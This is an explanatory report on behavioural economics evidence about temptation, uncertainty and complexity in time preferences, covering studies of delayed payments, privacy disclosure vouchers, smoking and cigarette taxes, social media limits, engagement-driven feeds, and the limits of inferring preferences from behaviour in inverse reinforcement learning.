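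In 2018, Watts, Duncan and Quan re-examined the older claim that waiting in the test reveals a lasting capacity for self-control. Among about 900 children, those who waited longer at age four did better at school at 15. The association was about half as large as in the original studies, and it shrank by a further two thirds when the researchers adjusted for family background, early ability and home environment. This is compatible with the idea that some children wait longer because the adults in their lives keep promises, but the data can't separate adults' reliability from everything else that differs between homes.

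### Rewards that are both immediate and certain

Uncertainty about the future also makes immediate rewards special, because only they are sure to arrive and people often give extra weight to certainty, which is called the certainty effect. For example, someone may prefer $3 for sure to an 80% chance of $4, but prefer a 40% chance of $4 to a 50% chance of $3, even though the second choice only halves both probabilities.

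A known risk that a promised payment will fall through can lead to choices that closely resemble temptation. Suppose a person believes that any promised payment has an 80% chance of surviving each day. Choosing between $3 now and $4 tomorrow then means choosing between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4, and the person takes the $3. If both payments are moved three days later, the chances are about 51% and 41%, and the person prefers the $4. On the third day, if the promises still stand, the $3 is certain again and the person takes it. This is a dynamic reversal, and it happens even though the person learned nothing new about the risk during the three days. A person who foresaw the reversal might even pay to commit to the $4 in advance.

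Adding risk without changing the dates can separate the two explanations. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024) describes a 1995 study in which Keren and Roelofsma did this with hypothetical money. The table shows the share of people who chose $50 over receiving $55 four weeks later.

| | $50 immediately | $50 in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both payments certain | 82% | 37% |
| Both payments with a 50% chance | 39% | 33% |

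Either delay or risk alone removed most of the $50's appeal, and adding the other made little further difference. In a model with present bias and ordinary expected utility, halving both chances would not have changed people's choices.

Reddinger's own experiment with real tasks gives estimates of beta for different chances that a choice would count:

| Chance that the choice on the day counts | Estimated beta |
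|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.01 |

With 180 workers, chance could easily explain the difference between the first two estimates, but not the difference between the first and the last.

These results rule out a beta that stays the same however uncertain the reward is. They don't show that certainty replaces temptation as the explanation, because risk could weaken temptation itself. A donut that may never arrive is probably less tempting than one on the counter. The results also affect how to interpret Halevy's main experiment, where a coin toss decided whether the early or the late choice counted, which may have hidden some present bias. In his second version, only the late choice could count, and slightly fewer students kept to their plans.

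### The same curve with no delay at all

In every explanation so far, people respond to something about the future. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested whether people produce hyperbolic curves simply because delayed payments are hard to value.

Researchers asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and "mirrors", such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%. The researchers paid the mirrors immediately, so patience, temptation and trust in the future were irrelevant. A mirror has a correct value, about $30.60 in this example, and any other answer is a mistake that can lose the participant money.

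People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. Suppose, for example, that someone values $50 shrunk once at $44, when it is really worth $48, and $50 shrunk 84 times at $15, when it is really worth less than $2. The first answer implies a loss of 12% per step and the second a loss of 1.4%. These answers look like hyperbolic discounting, because the person seems very impatient over short periods and patient over long ones, but they have only failed to adjust enough for the number of steps.

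With real delays, each extra year lowered people's apparent annual discount rate by 5.6 percentage points. With mirrors, 12 extra steps lowered it by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. Fitting the present-bias model to the mirror choices gave a beta of 0.85, even though those choices involved no waiting. People who valued mirrors highly also tended to value the matching delayed payments highly (correlation 0.34).

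In a second experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments and said how sure they were of each valuation. Impatience declined only a tenth as strongly in decisions that people were sure of and made consistently as in the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the decline comes from errors. This is weaker evidence than the mirrors, because temptation could also make people doubt that their answer reflects what they value. But in a third experiment, the researchers made the problem harder by writing amounts or dates as sums to solve, such as "(6*2/3−3) years", and giving people 25 seconds. This also made choices more hyperbolic.

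The published version of the paper, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), keeps these conclusions and states the hypothesis specifically for money. Other researchers have questioned the mirror method, though in studies of lotteries. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment by Oprea in which people valued lotteries and their riskless mirrors similarly. They found that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. Oprea replied that the criticism refutes claims he hadn't made and doesn't need for his argument. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of evidence with two other ways of finding mistakes in risky choices, and the three methods identified different choices as mistaken.

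If many people also misunderstood the mirrors for delays, the 86% may overstate the amount of error in ordinary choices about waiting. It would still be unsafe to infer temptation from the shape of a discount curve.

But complexity doesn't explain static reversals. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future, people's apparent annual discount rate fell by about 4 percentage points, as present bias predicts. In the mirrors, the corresponding change raised the rate by about 4 points. The wait between the two payments stays the same length, so failing to adjust for length can't cause the fall. An observer who wants to measure present bias should therefore shift both dates together instead of fitting a curve to waits of different lengths. The result could still reflect caution about whether the money will arrive, so the observer also needs to ask again when the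 earlier date comes.

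## Trading personal data for a larger voucher

People often say they value their privacy and then give away personal data for very little. In a 2005 study by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, nearly 90% of people said they were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. The legal scholar Cofone argues that it isn't a paradox, and ran an experiment with coffee vouchers to find out why people give their data away.

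### Why cheap disclosure is hard to interpret

Suppose a company offers $2 for permission to publish someone's name. A person who weighs this up accepts if the probability of harm times how much they would mind it, in dollars, is less than $2. Someone who would mind the harm as much as losing $150 but thinks it has a 1% chance of happening would accept, and so would someone who is sure of the harm but minds it only as much as losing $1.50. An observer who sees only the sale can't tell which of them cares about privacy.

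Their beliefs may also be wrong. Cofone cites findings that more than half of Americans think a company with a privacy policy can't trade their data, and that over 70% of people underestimate the risk of identity theft.

There may also be no contradiction. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that the privacy paradox comes from confusing general attitudes with particular decisions. For example, a person can guard their medical records closely and not mind who knows how they take their coffee.

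Choices about privacy are noisy too. In a study by Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein, people chose between a $10 gift card and a $12 card that gave them less privacy. 58% chose the $12 card when it was listed second, and 73% chose it when it was listed first.

### Temptation or uncertainty

Cofone concentrates on two explanations, temptation and uncertainty. In the first, people get the benefit of disclosure at once and any harm comes later, so they give the harm less weight than they would if they were deciding in advance. In the second, people don't know what companies will do with their data or how likely harm is, so they take the definite benefit while still caring about privacy. Cofone suggests that regulators should respond to temptation with cooling-off periods and ways for people to bind themselves, and to uncertainty with clearer information and a right to have data deleted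 later.

The uncertainty account relies on the idea that an unknown risk can look like impatience, but that idea is hard to apply to the harm from disclosing data. It works for promised rewards because a reward is worth less if it may never arrive. But a possible harm should count for as much as a certain harm of the same average size. Someone who thinks disclosure is equally likely to do no harm or $5 of harm should treat it as $2.50 of harm and refuse to disclose for $2. Uncertainty makes people accept too little for their data only if they also underestimate the harm, or ignore it because it is vague, as Cofone thinks they often do.

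Uncertainty gives people a reason to wait for more information, and Cofone's test relies on this. People who know they are prone to temptation should pay to commit to privacy in advance, while people who know they are uncertain should pay to keep the choice open.

### The vouchers

In the experiment, 357 participants from across the United States filled in a short online survey. As payment, they could have a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose immediately or a week later, after receiving an email with more details about the website. All vouchers would arrive a week after that email, regardless of when participants made their choice.

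In the control group, the vouchers were worth the same whether participants waited or decided immediately. In the second group, waiting lowered the value of each voucher by $1, and in the third, deciding immediately did.

| Group | Private voucher now | Disclosure voucher now | Choose later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
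| Deciding now costs $1 (120 people) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone counts the 14.4% who waited at a cost of $1 as paying for flexibility, and the 10% who took the private voucher at a cost of $1 as paying for commitment. Charging for an immediate decision raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging for waiting lowered it by only 7. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty is the main reason they discount future privacy.

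### Seventeen people against twelve

Only 17 of 118 people paid for flexibility, and 12 of 120 paid for commitment. If wanting flexibility and wanting commitment were equally common, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The experiment would have needed about 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Cofone acknowledges that the numbers are small and relies more on the shifts between groups.

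Some of the 12 may not have wanted commitment. Another 35 people in their group gave up $1 to lock in disclosure, which neither account explains, because a tempted person has no need to bind themselves to the tempting option and an uncertain person would wait. These 35 may have wanted to get the survey over with, or overlooked the price. In the control group, 32% of those who decided immediately took the private voucher. If the 47 people who paid to decide immediately had only wanted to be finished, we would expect about 15 of them to take it. Since 12 did, there is no sign that the offer especially attracted people who feared giving in later.

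That supports Cofone's view that few people wanted to commit to privacy. A dollar was also a steep price for flexibility, so some people who valued it may not have paid. Anyone could have $5 without disclosing anything, and nobody could get more than $7 by waiting, so keeping the choice open was worth at most $2, unless they would enjoy seeing their name on the website. The person who expects either no harm or $5 of harm would take the $5 voucher if they had to decide immediately. If they could find out first, they would take $7 half the time and $5 the other half, for an average of $6, so they would pay at most $1 to wait.

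But low demand for commitment can't rule out temptation, since Cofone accepts that naive people would pay for neither option. If 60% of people were tempted and one in six of them foresaw it, 10% would pay for commitment, the same share as in the experiment.

### The jump to 60.8%

The large rise in waiting may show only that people like an extra dollar. The offer to that group said the vouchers would "increase to $5 and $7" if they waited, so it read as a bonus for waiting.

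Suppose nobody is tempted or uncertain, and everyone would pay 40 cents to avoid answering another email. Then nobody waits if waiting is free or costs $1, and everybody waits if it pays $1. This is a more extreme version of the pattern that Cofone interprets as a preference for flexibility, although nobody in the example values flexibility.

The three groups together show roughly how much people valued waiting, after subtracting the trouble of deciding later:

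| Value of waiting | Share of people |
|---|---|
| More than $1 | 14% |
| Between $0 and $1 | 7% |
| Negative, but a $1 bonus is enough to make them wait | 39% |
| Negative, and a $1 bonus is not enough | 39% |

Cofone gives the last figure as 10%, but that leaves out the 35 people who locked in disclosure. When both options paid the same, 78% of people preferred to decide immediately. The jump shows that about half of them had little preference either way.

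The low starting point also makes the two shifts hard to compare. Only 21.8% of the control group waited, so a charge could lower that share by at most 21.8 points, while a bonus could raise it by up to 78.2. The charge deterred about a third of the people who would otherwise have waited, and the bonus persuaded about half of those who would otherwise have decided immediately. These fractions are much closer than the changes of 7 and 39 points, and the 7-point fall is not statistically significant.

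The limited room doesn't fully explain the difference, because the bonus still had the larger effect when the shifts are measured in odds, which partly allow for that limit. The bonus multiplied the odds of waiting by 5.6, while the charge cut them by 40%. But this means only that more people leaned slightly towards deciding immediately than towards waiting, which is hardly evidence of a wish for flexibility.

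### Nothing immediate and little to fear

The experiment gave people little reason to feel tempted, because even those who waited to choose would not get their voucher for another week. In the present-bias model, beta discounts the delayed voucher and any later harm equally, so a present-biased person would choose the same way on both dates and have no reason to pay for commitment. With hyperbolic discounting, the larger voucher would seem somewhat more attractive from one week away than from two, but the temptation would be much weaker than with a voucher they could spend immediately.

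Participants also had little to be uncertain about. Cofone used harmless information so that they wouldn't expect real consequences. The email told them that the website would list only names and favourite drinks, and that it had no direct link to any company's site. They could tell from this how embarrassing the website might be, but not whether a company would resell or leak their data years later, which is the kind of uncertainty Cofone's argument is about.

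Cofone notes that people may still be tempted to use an app that then collects their data. The experiment doesn't test this temptation, though many people give data away through apps like these.

Cofone doesn't report which voucher people chose after waiting. Those choices would have been useful, because the gap between the vouchers was $2 in every group and far more people waited in one group than in the others. If seeing the website's details or getting closer to the reward changed people's minds, the total share who disclosed should differ between the groups.

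### Casari's test with money

Cofone's design builds on Casari's (2009) *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*, which reached the opposite conclusion. Casari offered people delayed payments and tested whether they would pay to have fewer options later or to have more. The working paper (Casari, 2006) reported that exponential discounting couldn't account for two-thirds of the participants, and found demand for both commitment and flexibility. The published version concludes that commitment was widespread, which favours changing preferences over uncertainty as the explanation for choice reversals.

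People may treat money and personal data differently, but the two experiments also differ in whom they offered commitment to. Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, adapted Casari's method with 87 people in Australia. They first asked how long each person would wait for $130 instead of $100, starting from two different dates. Suppose someone would wait up to 7 weeks from the near date and up to 11 weeks from the far one. If the two payments are 8 weeks apart, they should plan to wait for the $130 but take the $100 when the time comes. Zhang and Greiner then offered to remove the $100 option in advance. Cofone, by contrast, offered everyone the same vouchers without knowing who was likely to change their mind.

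Demand for commitment was modest, even with offers designed for each person. The table shows its range across two payment sizes, both for people who became less patient as the date approached and for those who became more patient.

| Terms for removing the tempting option | Share of inconsistent people who accepted |
|---|---|
| Free | 16–31% |
| Costs $2 | 3–7% |
| Adds 3 days to the wait | 8–19% |
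| Shortens the wait by 3 days | 44–55% |

A small bonus raised acceptance to about half, similar to the effect of an extra dollar on waiting in Cofone's experiment. Zhang and Greiner also found no sign that inconsistent people were more likely than others to accept, so in their data, wanting commitment was a poor guide to who had inconsistent preferences.

Wanting flexibility is not a reliable sign of uncertainty either. In *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016) studied donors who refuse to give now but agree to give later. The social pressure of being asked, rather than poor self-control, makes these donors inconsistent, and they prefer flexibility to commitment.

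*Choice Reversal without Temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) provides better evidence for uncertainty. Participants had to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise, either that day, two weeks later or four weeks later. Anyone who only discounts the future, with or without present bias, should want to put the noise off for as long as possible, both in advance and on the day. Temptation therefore couldn't explain a change of plan, yet many participants changed theirs. Of the 114 who could bid for the right to revise their choice, 44 wanted it. About two-thirds of participants made listening that same day their first choice. A similar wish to get things over with may explain why most of Cofone's control group decided immediately.

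### A sharper test

A better version of the voucher experiment would separate the wish to be finished from the wish for commitment. Zhang and Greiner did this by asking people who had chosen to commit to still send a confirmation email on the later date, so committing didn't save them any trouble. Researchers could also promise the website's details to only some of the people who wait. If uncertainty is the reason for waiting, those who expect to learn something should pay more to wait.

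Contracts for fewer gym visits helped Carrera and colleagues measure noise, and an offer to lock in disclosure would do the same for the voucher experiment. The experiment seems to need this check, since 35 people paid to lock in disclosure.

To find naive people, the researchers would have to compare participants' forecasts with their later choices. In *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, Coutts and Toussaert (2025) plan to do this with 700 people and a tedious computer task. A week in advance, people choose how much work they want to do and give the probability that they will end up choosing each possible amount. They then pay a penny for each option they add to an empty menu and a penny for each option they remove from a full one, so the same person can show a wish for flexibility, commitment or both at the same price. The stated probabilities show whether people are uncertain, and can be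 checked against their later choices.

The researchers could also ask people to put a price on their privacy, since Strack and Taubinsky show that pricing the options can reveal inconsistency. Suppose that two weeks in advance, people ask for an average of $3 to have their name published. After reading about the website, half ask for $1 and half for $5. The new information explains these changes, since the average is still $3. But suppose the average falls to $2 among people who can spend the voucher immediately and stays at $3 among people who have the same information but must wait for the voucher. Then the immediate reward lowered the first group's price.

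## Smoking and social media use

People who have smoked for years want cigarettes partly because of the ones they have already smoked. An observer therefore can't assume that someone who smokes a pack a day is repeatedly failing to resist temptation, because they may be following a plan that makes sense given the habit they now have. The same two explanations could apply to people who spend hours a day on social media.

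### Smoking as a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan. In their model, smoking adds to a person's stock of past consumption, and a fixed share of that stock fades each period. A larger stock makes a smoker worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more attractive.

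A rational smoker considers the full price of a cigarette, which is the shop price plus the value of the future harm. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. This happens when a larger stock of past smoking raises the appeal of smoking by more than it raises the full price.

A rational smoker who expects a price rise will therefore cut down before it happens. This example uses invented numbers and covers only January and February. In each month, the first unit of smoking is worth 10 to the smoker, each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before, and a unit costs 2. Each unit smoked in January makes every unit smoked in February worth 0.5 more, but also does 7.5 of harm in February. At the start of January, the government announces a tax that will raise the price to 5 in February.

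| Smoker | Smoking in January without the tax | Smoking in January after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the future | 8 | 8 |
| Rational | 6 | 4 |
| Present-biased (beta = 0.8) | 6.5 | 5 |

The rational smoker will smoke less in February because of the tax, and so will benefit less from the habit built up by smoking in January. The habit will still do the same harm, so the smoker has reason to cut down straight away.

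Becker and Murphy offer some evidence that smokers look ahead. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Smokers who ignored the future would not have responded to news about diseases that were decades away.

The model also explains some behaviour that looks impulsive. For a strongly addictive good, there can be a critical level of the stock above which consumption keeps growing and below which it falls to nothing. A stressful period can push someone past this level and leave them addicted after the stress is over. A rational person who decides to end a strong addiction will stop abruptly. An observer therefore can't infer a loss of control just because someone's use escalates quickly or they quit cold turkey.

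### Present bias and the best cigarette tax

Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) adds present bias to this model and shows that the prediction stays much the same. In the example, the present-biased smoker cuts January's smoking from 6.5 to 5 units after the announcement. A rational smoker would do exactly the same if the habit were slightly weaker (0.41 instead of 0.5) and the harm smaller (5.9 instead of 7.5). The tax would reduce February's smoking by 3.75 units for the present-biased smoker and 3.6 for the rational one, so an observer would need very precise data to tell them apart.

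Gruber and Köszegi also tested whether real smokers look ahead. Earlier studies had checked whether next year's prices affect this year's smoking, but smokers could rarely have known those prices. Of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislators passed only 8 at least a year before they took effect. Gruber and Köszegi instead looked at the months after legislators had passed a tax rise but before it took effect.

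Cigarette sales rose between the announcement of a tax rise and the day it took effect, because people stocked up. In California, for example, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a 25-cent tax rise. Sales are therefore a poor measure of how much people smoke. Birth records, which include how much each mother smokes, are a better measure, and they showed that mothers smoked less once a state had announced a tax rise, before the price changed.

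New mothers are not typical smokers, and some may have been less willing to admit to smoking while the tax was in the news. But if the result is right, these smokers were not ignoring the future. Comparing responses to near and distant tax rises could, in principle, also show whether they were present-biased, but Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise for this.

The two models imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers are rational, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others. One widely cited estimate put that harm at 33 cents a pack, leaving out second-hand smoke and low birth weight. If smokers are present-biased, the tax should also correct for the harm to themselves that they don't fully take into account.

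Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack of cigarettes costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life. They assume a beta of 0.9 from one month to the next, so the smoker ignores a tenth of this harm, or about $3.05. The best tax is lower than that, because a sophisticated smoker already smokes less now in order to smoke less later. They calculate that it ranges from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack, depending on how fast the habit fades and how strongly past smoking affects present smoking. Gruber and Köszegi conclude that the tax should be at least about $1 higher than rational addiction implies, because smokers adjust to tax changes too quickly for the lowest figure to be plausible.

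They assumed this beta rather than estimating it from smokers' behaviour. In one of their middle cases, the best tax is $1.70 with a beta of 0.9. By the same formula, it would be about $0.83 with a beta of 0.95 and zero with a beta of 1. Data on how smokers respond to prices are not yet enough to determine which beta is right.

Smokers' forecasts are more informative. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of high school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of those had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. This fits naive present bias, though teenagers might also underestimate how addictive nicotine is without being present-biased.

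### Smokers who put their own money at risk

A rational addict might pay for nicotine gum, which makes quitting less unpleasant, but has no reason to agree to a penalty for smoking. A sophisticated present-biased smoker might want one. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested this with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them a contract under which they paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

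Eighty-three people, or 11%, signed the contract. On average they put in about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Compared with people who turned the contract down, they were more likely to say they tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke (66% against 51%), as a sophisticated smoker would.

A year after the offer, everyone was scheduled for a surprise test with no money at stake. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, of whom 9–15% passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who missed the test. A model with habit would predict a lasting effect, since six months without cigarettes would reduce the stock of past smoking.

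The size of the effect is harder to accept. Only 21 of the 83 signers passed the surprise test. Even if none of these 21 would have quit without the contract, they could have raised the pass rate among all 781 people offered it by only 2.7 points. The comparable estimate, which counts everyone who missed the test as a smoker, is about 3.5 points. So part of the estimate must come from chance or from people who quit after turning the contract down. About 42% of the 2,000 smokers also have no surprise test result.

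Even if the contract helped people quit, the penalty may not have been the reason. A deposit collector visited at least 76 of the 83 signers every week, and these visits could have served as a reminder or as social pressure. Of three signers interviewed later, one said he had joined partly to save for his wife's medicine, and two who had quit thought they would eventually have quit anyway.

The take-up rate is also weak evidence of how common temptation is. Most people opened their accounts with the minimum deposit of about $1, so signing was a weak commitment at first. The people who refused may have been rational or naive, or may not have trusted the bank.

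Of those who signed, 54 failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues suggest that these smokers may have underestimated their present bias, or may have accepted the risk in order to make a serious attempt to quit. Those who failed had deposited an average of 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who passed, so many of them may have given up long before the test.

### Whether taxes make smokers happier

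Another way to compare the models is to ask smokers how they feel. A cigarette tax should make a rational smoker worse off, because anyone who would gain from smoking less could already do so without it. A sophisticated present-biased smoker may be better off, because the tax helps them smoke less in future.

Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, compared cigarette taxes with answers to happiness surveys from about 36,000 people in the United States and 100,000 in Canada. They predicted who was likely to smoke from characteristics such as age, education and income, and found that in both countries these people became happier relative to others when their state or province raised the tax. Each extra cent of tax reduced the share of likely smokers who said they were unhappy by 0.16 percentage points in the United States and 0.05 in Canada.

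These effects are so large that they are hard to believe. In the United States, a 50-cent tax would reduce unhappiness among likely smokers by as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top. Gruber and Mullainathan also calculate that if the effect came entirely from people smoking less, a 60% fall in smoking would leave no unhappy smokers.

It is more plausible that other things were also improving for people likely to smoke. Gruber and Mullainathan checked several possibilities, including local unemployment, other taxes, government spending and benefits to smokers' spouses, and none of them explained the result. Finding the same pattern in two countries is also some evidence against a coincidence. But these checks can't rule out every change that affected likely smokers more than other people.

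Timing is another difficulty. A rational smoker who cuts down because of a tax may feel worse at first and better later, and surveys taken years afterwards would record only the improvement. The Canadian surveys were large enough to compare changes in happiness from one survey to the next, and likely smokers again became happier after tax rises. But the surveys were at least a year apart, by which time the hardest part of giving up would be over.

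The opposite result wouldn't have ruled out temptation either. Naive smokers, who see no need for help, would feel that a tax only costs them money. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where resisting temptation is unpleasant in itself, a higher price doesn't reduce that unpleasantness as long as the person can still afford to smoke.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Phones record their own use, which makes social media easier to study than smoking. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and measured the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The study aimed to separate habit, where using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow, from self-control problems, where people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance.

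To measure habit, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. After the payments stopped, these people faced the same incentives as everyone else, so if habit played no part, their use should have returned to normal at once.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers let some people set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it immediately. Habit alone gives no reason to want such a limit. The researchers also asked people to predict their own use, to learn whether they foresaw these problems.

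| Measure | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use while the bonus was available | 56 minutes a day less (39%) | People respond to the payment |
| Use in the next three weeks | 19 minutes a day less | Habit |
| Use in the three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day less | A habit that fades slowly |
| Use after the announcement but before the bonus | Little or no change | People don't act on what they know about habit |
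| Use with optional limits, over 12 weeks | 22 minutes a day less (16%) | Self-control problems |
| Predictions by people with neither bonus nor limits | 6 minutes a day too low | Slight naivety |

The lack of change before the bonus is evidence against rational addiction. People heard about the bonus three weeks ahead, so a rational addict would have started cutting down early, like the smoker who hears about a future tax. The early response was only 12% of what the study's model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit. Yet people correctly predicted that the bonus would still affect their use after it ended. They seem to have understood how habit works but not considered it when deciding whether to use their phones.

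The limits are better evidence of temptation than the gym contracts described earlier, because people kept using them rather than just accepting an unfamiliar offer once. Of those who could set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature, and those who used the limits more tended to report more signs of addiction. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and the researchers expect the feature would have had less effect without this help.

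### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This reduction is more than twice the effect of the limits because it includes the long-run effect of habit. Using the apps less today makes people want them less tomorrow, which reduces use further.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After people cut their use by 56 minutes a day for three weeks, their use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three after that. If the effect keeps fading at this rate, each minute cut now lowers later use by about 0.9 minutes in total. A permanent cut of 22 minutes a day would then grow to about 42 minutes.

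The effect of the limits declined slightly over the 12 weeks, although it should have grown by about two thirds if habit matters this much. Allcott and colleagues think people may have lost some motivation. Fixed limits could also hide a weakening habit, because someone with a limit of 60 minutes may use all 60 whether they would like 90 or only 70. The experiment directly supports a reduction of 22 minutes, but the figure of 48 depends on the model.

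There are also reasons to think 48 is too low. The main estimate assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, so it understates the effect if they didn't. Adjusting the sample to look more like the US population also raises the figure. If people use social media more when their friends do, the effect across a whole population would be larger still.

Individuals can also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

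Someone who wants to spend half an hour less on Instagram may still be much better off with it than without it. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. It estimates that users get between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in total value a year from a single platform.

Effects on well-being were small. The bonus improved an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. The brief also cites a 2025 paper on an experiment in which people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a related index.

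These estimates come from adults during the first year of the pandemic, before short videos became as common as they are now. Newer feeds may be more tempting, more useful or both, so the 31% figure may no longer be accurate.

### A better feed or a more tempting one

A social media company can see how long people stay on its platform, but not whether they are glad they stayed. This difference now matters in court, where a US jury in March 2026 found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

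*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models a platform that wants only to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement, meaning how much they use it. Each user has two sets of preferences. One drives impulsive choices, and the other guides longer-term plans. The user's welfare depends on the second.

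A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead the platform. A user opens a feed and reads good items, each worth 2 to their planning side. After each good item, there is a fixed chance that the good items run out. Every later item wastes time and is worth −1. The planning side then wants to leave, but each time there is some chance that the user reads another item on impulse.

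| Feed | Good items, on average | Wasted items, on average | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Better | 7 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| More tempting | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| More tempting still | 4 | 9 | 13 | −1 |

The better feed and the more tempting one both increase the average session from 7 items to 10, but the better feed more than doubles the value to the user, while the more tempting one cuts it by more than half. After the first item, the better feed has an average of six good items and three wasted ones, while the more tempting feed has three good items and six wasted ones. Because both kinds of item run out in the same random way, any given session length is equally common on both feeds. A platform therefore couldn't tell them apart from session lengths, even with unlimited data.

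In the last row, the feed is so tempting that opening it makes the user worse off. A user who foresees this stops opening it. If a platform kept making its feed more tempting, sessions would get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* finds the same pattern in its own model, where users can also have long sessions but get very little out of them. It also finds that whether higher engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changes.

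To tell the two feeds apart, the platform has to observe choices that the planning side makes, such as whether to open the feed. Suppose the user has something else to do each evening, equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 12. They would open the better feed on 11 evenings out of 12 and the more tempting one on only 2. Observing when people open the app works less well if they do so out of habit or on impulse, as many probably do. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, more than 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up.

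The platform could also offer limits in advance. In the example, a way to leave as soon as the good items run out would be worth 3 to users of the better feed and 6 to users of the more tempting one. Naive users wouldn't see the need for it, but their forecasts of how long they would stay would be too low. If they expected to leave when the good items ran out, they would predict sessions of 7 items with the better feed and 4 with the more tempting one, but both last 10.

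Comparing people's forecasts with their actual use would miss those who know they will stay on too long. In the 2020 experiment, people without the bonus or limits underestimated their use by only 6 minutes a day, although the researchers' model attributes 48 minutes a day to self-control problems. A platform would therefore also need to see what limits people set.

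## How far behaviour alone can fix preferences

Every comparison so far started from a short list of explanations, such as temptation, plain preference and a false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such a list, no amount of behaviour can rule out any preference.

### One choice, four explanations

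Armstrong and Mindermann work in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer what someone wants from what they do. These researchers call a utility function a reward function. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

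At least four combinations explain someone taking a donut instead of a salad:

| Planner | Value of the donut | Value of the salad |
|---|---|---|
| Full optimality: picks the option worth most | 1 | 0 |
| No preferences: takes the donut whatever the options are worth | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect anti-optimality: picks the option worth least | −1 | 0 |
| Present bias: halves everything that isn't immediate | 6 now, −8 tomorrow | 0 |

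The last row describes the tempted person from the start of this report. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like those in the first three rows degenerate, because anyone can build them mechanically for any behaviour.

Suppose the person also orders a salad for tomorrow and pays to have the donut shop closed. Those choices would count against an ordinary liking for donuts, but the degenerate pairs still fit them. The fully optimal version gives a value of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so eating a donut at the counter, ordering a salad a day ahead and paying for the closure all get 1.

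Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so observing more behaviour can't help.

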